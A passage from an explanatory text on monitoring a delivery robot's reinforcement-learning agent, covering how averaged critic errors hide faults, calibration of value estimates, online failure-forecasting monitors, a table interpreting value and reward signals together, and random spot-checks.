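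Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose half the trips start 5 cells from the dock and half start 15 cells away, and the critic outputs −11.1 for all of them. The true values are −5.6 and −16.7, which average −11.1, so the average error is zero. Grouping the trips by forecast doesn't reveal the errors, because all the forecasts are the same. Grouping them by starting cell shows errors of +5.6 and −5.6.

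For this reason, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* scores its monitors on whether failed runs get higher risk scores than successful ones and on whether the risk scores match the actual failure rates. The lazy critic would do no better than chance on the first measure but well on the second. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a method for correcting value predictions after training, with guarantees for limited data. The method adjusts the scale of the critic's output, so it could correct a general overestimate but couldn't make the lazy critic's estimates depend on distance.

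The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* keeps learning from the results of runs. It reads the frozen policy's internal features, outputs a risk score during the run, and receives the outcome afterwards. These updates change only the last layer of the monitor's network. Some monitors described in earlier sections gradually come to classify a fault as normal. This one is partly protected, because a failed run counts as a failure however common failures become. But the method assumes that the outcomes are correct, so a false arrival signal would train it to classify abandoned parcels as successes.

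The comparison also comes too late to help with the trip it covers, but the operator can use it to decide how far to trust the value on the next one. The table shows what the two signals suggest together, where "normal" means normal for the reference data.

| Value estimate | Reward | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Usually a healthy agent; otherwise a fault that both signals miss, such as a false arrival signal or harm that the reward rule omits | Check a few results by hand |
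| Normal | Low | The critic is wrong about the present conditions: spinning or worn wheels, a wrong goal, a new reward rule | Believe the reward, and look for the cause in the sensors, the world and the rule |
| Low | Normal | An early warning, a misread scene, or a reward that is too generous | Inspect at once if an accident would be expensive, otherwise wait for the next results |
| Low | Low | A fault that the critic recognises, or simply a harder job, such as parcels 15 cells away | Look at the TD errors, which average zero if the job is merely harder |

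When both signals are normal, the operator can find a hidden fault only by checking the actual results. The checks don't have to be frequent, but the operator should choose the trips at random. If 5 per cent of deliveries fail while both signals stay normal, the chance of finding at least one failure in n checks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That chance reaches 95 per cent at 59 checks, which takes about two months if a nurse checks whether one parcel a day has arrived.
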